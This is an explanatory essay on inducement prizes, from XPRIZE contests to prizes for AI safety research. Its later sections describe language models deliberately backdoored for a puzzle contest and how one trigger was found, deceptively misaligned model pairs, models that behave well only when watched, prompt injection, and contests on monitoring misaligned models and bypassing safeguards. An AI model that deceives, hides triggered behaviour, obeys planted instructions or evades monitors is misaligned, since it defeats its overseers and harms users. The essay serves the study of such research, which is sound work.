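The Ansari XPRIZE led directly to one small suborbital business, which took two decades to carry a few dozen people. The prize probably also helped make private spaceflight respectable, but government contracts did far more to build the orbital industry.

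### Cancelled, expired and disputed prizes

Several later XPRIZEs ended without a winner. The foundation announced the Archon Genomics XPRIZE in 2006, offering $10 million to the first team to sequence 100 human genomes in 10 days for no more than $10,000 each. It later lowered the limit to $1,000 per genome and required greater accuracy. Only two teams signed up. The foundation cancelled the contest in 2013, and Diamandis said that companies could already sequence a genome for less than $5,000 and that innovation had outpaced the prize. Sequencing firms were competing for a market worth far more than $10 million, so the prize gave them little reason to change their plans.

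The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon and drive it 500 meters. Further prizes brought the total to $30 million. The foundation extended the deadline several times, but the competition expired without a winner in March 2018, before any team had launched. A lander built by SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, crashed on the Moon a year later. In February 2024, Intuitive Machines became the first private company to make a soft landing there, under a NASA delivery contract.

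A dispute over XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion raises the separate question of whether entrants can trust the judges. The competition, launched in December 2020 with a total purse of $15 million, sought alternatives to chicken breast and fish fillet. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists* reports that a rule introduced partway through gave the title sponsor, an Abu Dhabi government body called ASPIRE, 90 days to claim any future investment or licensing deal before other investors could. Several companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, left in early 2023 because they could not raise venture capital on those terms.

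Six teams reached the final in July 2024, and that autumn they learned that nobody would receive the three top prizes, worth a combined $10 million. Four of them objected in a joint statement, saying that they had met every pass-or-fail criterion and that the rules then gave the prizes to the three highest scorers. Kantha Shelke, a judge, replied that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum score.

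XPRIZE (2024) confirmed that it had declared no winner and had paid $3 million at the semifinal stage. In its statement, it said that the judges had sole discretion over whether to declare a winner, and it did not mention the 90-day rule. XPRIZE had warned entrants in the small print that it might make no award. But a team deciding how much to spend needs to know what will earn the money, and two contestants told AgFunderNews that they would not have entered if they had known how the judging would work.

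The foundation still reports a large return on the competition. According to XPRIZE's *Feed The Next Billion*, investors put $1.94 billion into the teams' solutions, an "impact" of 133 times the prize money. Dividing $1.94 billion by the full $15 million prize gives a similar figure, 129, but XPRIZE paid out only a fifth of that prize. The calculation also seems to credit the contest with investment that food companies might have raised anyway.

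### XPRIZE's competitions on AI

XPRIZE has run at least three competitions connected with AI. The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, which ran from 2016 to 2021, offered $5 million for projects that used AI to address major social problems. Each team chose its own problem, so the judges had to compare projects with very different aims. They gave the $3 million grand prize to Zzapp Malaria, an Israeli company that uses AI to plan the treatment of mosquito breeding sites.

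Build with Gemini, a $2 million contest backed by Google, gave entrants 90 days to build an AI business that could grow. XPRIZE (2026) named Lucas Martinic's Polyfork the winner in September 2026. That same month, the film trailer *The Gifted* won the Future Vision XPRIZE (Google, *The Gifted wins Future Vision XPRIZE*, 2026). That competition sought optimistic science fiction and offered $3.5 million, most of it to turn the winning trailer into a full-length film. Diamandis was tired of films like *The Terminator* and wanted to give people a more hopeful picture of technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, 2026). The rules excluded films that AI had written and made without a person in charge.

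None of the three was about making AI systems safe. In September 2026 XPRIZE's website listed six current competitions, including the two that had just ended, and three more for which XPRIZE was raising money. None of these was about AI safety either. Their subjects ranged from wildfires and desalination to ovarian health. XPRIZE depends on sponsors to pay for its contests, so it may lack one on AI safety only because nobody has offered to fund it.

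## Proposals and trials of prizes for AI safety research

In 2017 a new donor to alignment research asked on an online forum why there was no XPRIZE for AI safety. The donor had looked for, but not found, a way to compare the few organizations then working on alignment. The donor hoped a prize would provide a measure of progress and open the problem to outsiders.

One commenter tried to model a winning condition for AI safety on the Ansari XPRIZE, which had turned the large aim of private space travel into a measurable flight. The prize would reward an AI that could take over a complex video-game world but still tended to do good there, in the opinion of a panel of human judges. The AI would have to be superhuman inside the game but not outside it, and unaware that it was being tested.

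The proposed prize would be harder to judge than the Ansari XPRIZE. An altimeter can show whether a craft reached 100 kilometers, but the panel would have to decide what counts as doing good. Good conduct in a game is also weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization that had wanted to run a large prize fund for years, replied that the most important advances at the time would turn informal ideas into crude first formal definitions. It said judges could easily disagree about whether a definition captured the idea. Winning conditions are easier to write for subjects that have already made technical progress, so prizes might draw people away from the work that mattered most. Another commenter concluded that prizes were probably a bad idea without objectively measurable targets.

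These objections were stronger in 2017, when much alignment research was theoretical, than they are now that researchers can run experiments on language models. But they still apply to much of the field, and people who have designed prizes since then have had to work around them.

### Three later designs

Under a forum proposal from early 2024, techniques would be judged by experience in use, which avoided the need for a technical definition of alignment. The prize fund would hold at least $10 million, and one team could win $5 million or more. AI companies would pay if they had used an entrant's technique for at least three months in a product at or near human-level general intelligence and no safety problem had become apparent.

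Three months of use can show a good deal about frequent, visible failures. If a product handles 100 million conversations without a failure, and later conversations are similar, the failure rate is below about 3 in 100 million, with 95 percent confidence. Rare accidents are much harder to rule out. Suppose a system built with a flawed technique causes a serious accident once every two years on average, at random times. The chance of three months without an accident is *e*^(−3/24), or 88 percent, so the flawed technique would usually win the prize. Neither calculation covers a system that behaves well only while people are watching it, one of the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

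The payment rule also has problems. Companies use many safety measures at once, so three months without an incident would not show which ones had worked. A company would also owe money only if it adopted a technique and admitted doing so, which makes the prize a small fee for using safety research. The author thought the sums were too small to tempt companies to cheat, and would let companies ask donors to cover their share.

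A more ambitious plan appeared in May 2026, in an essay for a contest about how the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the AI company OpenAI, should spend its money. The essay proposes that the foundation commit billions of dollars to prizes. Small contests would first collect ideas for outcomes worth paying for, safety researchers would price each one, and lawyers and economists would then draft the terms. Illustrative prices include $1.2 billion for software that automatically traces how a model produces its behavior, and $80 million for an hour's meeting between a safety expert and the president. Investors could back contestants in return for equity, so people without savings could still enter.

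The essay treats XPRIZE partly as a warning, citing the dispute over Feed the Next Billion, and proposes spending a few million dollars on getting the rules right. But a sponsor who has put a price on an outcome still needs a way to recognize it. One of the essay's examples is a cheap security measure that reduces the risk of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Independent forecasters would estimate the reduction. Major thefts are probably too rare to test those estimates quickly, so entrants would in practice be competing to persuade the forecasters.

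A reader objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI systems may already be able to work on the few that do. The author replied that AI systems do best when they get a score that improves gradually, whereas prizes suit problems with an explicit goal and no known route to it. The author's main example was formal verification, or mathematically proving that a system has a stated property. Such a proof is a good target for a prize, but somebody must first state the property, which is the difficulty raised in 2017.

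In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Delaney looked for areas of the field where a judge could verify success. Delaney considered the most promising targets to be devices that verify how people use computing power. One would convert a data center so that it could run finished AI models but not train new ones. A sponsor could reward a working prototype that met set cost and quality standards, or make an advance market commitment to buy a certain number. This proposal comes closest to the Ansari condition, although a judge would also have to determine whether a data center's owner could defeat the device.

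Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. A sponsor could instead offer a prize of perhaps billions of dollars and pay it when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem. But Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize for the final solution would reward poorly.

AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, falls somewhere in between. Entrants could use a weak model to build a monitor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model that the organizers have deliberately misaligned. The rules could set a minimum success rate and a maximum computing budget. Such a contest would be easy to score, but a monitor that catches deliberately induced misbehavior might miss the kind that arises by accident.

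Delaney also argues that prize donors can keep their money invested until they pay out, which might more than double it. A commenter on the post pointed out that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today.

None of these three authors mentions the Orteig Prize. The 2024 author names XPRIZE only as an organization that might take up the idea, while the 2026 essay discusses several of its contests. Delaney uses DARPA's driverless-vehicle races as a historical example, crediting them with bringing diverse talent into the field. But most alignment research has no equivalent of a desert race's finish line.

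### Prizes for AI in general

Cuéllar and colleagues want prizes of at least $1 million for each of their 18 milestones, one of which is a workable procedure for auditing AI systems. In support, they list 18 past prizes, 12 of which paid out, in a median of three years. However, they chose the list themselves, and 15 of the 18 are XPRIZEs. It omits Feed the Next Billion, which had ended without a grand-prize winner a few months earlier, and the median covers only the contests that paid. Government interest in prizes is growing. CSET counted 27 federal AI and cybersecurity contests worth $36 million in 2024, up from 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020. The Department of Defense offered about 90% of the 2024 money. A group of senators proposed an AI Grand Challenges Act in 2024, which did not pass, and its sponsors have tried again. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator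 Cory Booker's office, summarizes the new bill. The National Science Foundation would run contests with prizes of at least $1 million, and at least $10 million for one on cancer. The listed topics include explainability but not alignment.

### What past contests produced

The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, accepted almost any good work on the subject. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and paid 6, 5, 2 and 4 people. The organizers blamed the decline on the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to run. One participant suspected that newcomers had seen the polished winning entries and given up. An observer noticed that the winners all seemed to be working on alignment already, or to have financial support that let them do so. One winner replied that the work had been a spare-time project. If the observer was broadly right, the prize did little to find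 people a grant-maker would have missed.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, sought solutions to a narrower problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It wanted a training method that would make an AI system answer simple questions honestly whenever it knew the answer. For every method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the trained model would give a bad answer despite knowing better. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that handled all the known counterexamples.

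This avoided the measurement problem, because the judges only had to check a proposal against a list of failures, not define a complete solution. However, a proposal could win and later fail on a counterexample that nobody had imagined.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, well below the $50,000 maximum. It also awarded 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total paid to $274,000. The center continued working on the problem afterward.

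According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on the center's board. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He did not think he had produced an exciting advance in alignment, but he felt he now understood the problem. Another entrant, new to the field, said the main benefit was learning how the center's researchers thought. The contest therefore seems to have worked better as training than as a way to buy a solution.

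The Inverse Scaling Prize, held from June to October 2022, sought important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, although larger models usually do better. A computer could test whether the larger models did worse. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* announced a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other awards. In one winning task, a model had to finish the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy." Larger models were more likely to write the familiar "fonder" instead.

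The organizers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), reports 99 submissions and 11 awards, all third prizes. In *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organizers wrote that they had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have justified the grand prize. They still considered the winning tasks useful tests of practical issues.

Many of the results did not last. Commenters on the second-round announcement noted that Google's largest PaLM model reversed the trend on most of the tasks, although it often did little better than guessing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored close to 100 percent on another winning task, though it was unclear whether OpenAI had trained it to avoid that mistake. A prize with a precise condition and honest winners can therefore still pay for a finding that stops being true within months. One winning task did anticipate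 a lasting problem, prompt injection, by showing that larger models were more likely to obey an instruction planted in text that they were only supposed to copy.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the SafeBench competition to fund better ways to measure safety. The contest opened in March 2024 with $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks, or standard tests (*USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*). It had attracted nearly 100 entries by the February 2025 deadline, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three winners received $50,000 each, and five received $20,000 each.

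SafeBench's winners have the clearest record of practical use. Before the award, the US and UK government AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had all used one of the top winners, a set of 40 hacking exercises called Cybench, to evaluate models. Another top winner, AgentDojo, tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection. Its makers had presented it at a major conference in 2024, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. The contest was already open by then and may have encouraged some of this work, but researchers also had the usual academic reasons to do it. For these two benchmarks, SafeBench looks more like a recognition prize than an inducement prize.

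Later prizes could base their winning conditions on benchmarks like these. Poser, one of the second-prize winners, consists of 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair is aligned and the other is deceptively misaligned, and a detector has to use their internal workings to tell which is which. Another second-prize winner has more than 13,000 questions that test what a model knows about itself and its situation. It could help check whether an AI meets the 2017 commenter's requirement that it not know it is being tested.

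### Contests with a hidden answer

Organizers can also create a problem whose answer they already know. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, offered $50,000 for finding backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that only a particular input triggers. The organizers had put one in each of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large model whose weights are public, and another in a small warm-up model.

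tushard writes in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that Jane Street later reported about 15 people had solved the warm-up and three had fully solved the first large model. That model's trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and the model responded by computing the next step. Nobody fully solved the other two large models. These failures support CSET's argument about unclaimed prizes, since they give researchers a useful measure of how far current methods can go.

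The condition was less exact than it looked, because the warm-up trigger was supposed to be the first 15 digits of pi, but many general mentions of pi also set it off. The large models sometimes behaved strangely for reasons unrelated to the backdoors, and contestants spent time on these false leads. Preparing the puzzle was also expensive. The organizers apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, according to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, nearly as much as the prize money.

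*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant spent weeks studying the models' responses and internal activity without success. On the last day the entrant compared the altered weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, noticed that the changes favored the letter O and the period, and got from there to the Game of Life with help from another AI model. The entrant thought the contest was meant to encourage new methods, but admitted finding none. The comparison required an unaltered copy of the model, which an inspector might not have when looking for a backdoor that a developer had hidden in its own model.

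Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held that summer, offered $50,000 for software that detects when a language model is lying. Its rules dealt with several of the usual problems of prizes. The organizers scored entries on hidden data to make the test harder to game, gave computing access to teams that needed it, and required entrants to publish their code. The score was roughly the chance that a detector would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. Deciding what counts as a lie remained difficult. The organizers defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and inferred belief from whether the model consistently showed the relevant knowledge elsewhere. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also used hidden data, and ranked entrants by how often they could pick out the more robust model in a pair.

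Contests on AI capabilities have drawn far more entrants. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams for a contest on puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Andy Konwinski, one of Cuéllar's co-authors, promised $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90 percent on a coding test. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports 616 teams in the first round. Automatic scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a team can enter with little effort and quickly learn how it did. More people also know how to build such systems than how to do alignment research, and some of these prizes were larger.

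### New prizes and the scale of grants

Since August 2026, sponsors have announced several more prizes. The largest, for cooperation between AI companies, would be worth far more than any earlier safety contest. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reported in October that SFC, a charitable organization, was offering $5 million to $20 million for safety inspections of leading AI companies before they release models. An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival company to help. The investor Jaan Tallinn is putting up at least $5 million. Confirming that an inspection took place is easy, but judging how thorough it was is much harder, especially when the auditor, the rival and the inspected company may all want to report success.

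Other new prizes are much smaller. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for bypassing AI models' safeguards. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers $20,000 for the best research on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline in May 2027.

Some funders have given up on technical winning conditions and openly rely on judgment. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, paid first prizes of $50,000 for essays that challenged its views on AI. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in awards for research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction, after giving out $27,000 in July. These are recognition prizes, but Harms hopes to make them regular and large enough that researchers will aim for them, and plans to award more than $60,000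 in December. The funder would then not need to write a winning condition, but researchers would have to guess what the judge will like. Harms acknowledges that the first awards reflect one person's view.

Grant funding is still far larger than prize funding. The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At $1.30 to the pound, the £27 million is more than 40 times the total of about $820,000 that the ELK, Inverse Scaling, SafeBench and Jane Street contests offered or paid.

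The grant program also drew more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, without offering a prize. The successful projects include some in economics and cognitive science. Staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A rejected applicant lost the time spent on a proposal, whereas the loser of a prize contest may have done the whole project unpaid. But the reviewers had to choose projects based on plans, and it will take years to learn how many of those plans were good.

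Amazon has tried to combine the two approaches. In its 2025 tournament, some teams built automated attacks on AI coding models and others built defenses, which lost points for blocking too many legitimate requests (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship, plus computing credits, and the winners received more. Teams could therefore take part without savings or investors, but because Amazon also paid the losers, it gave up the main saving that a prize offers.
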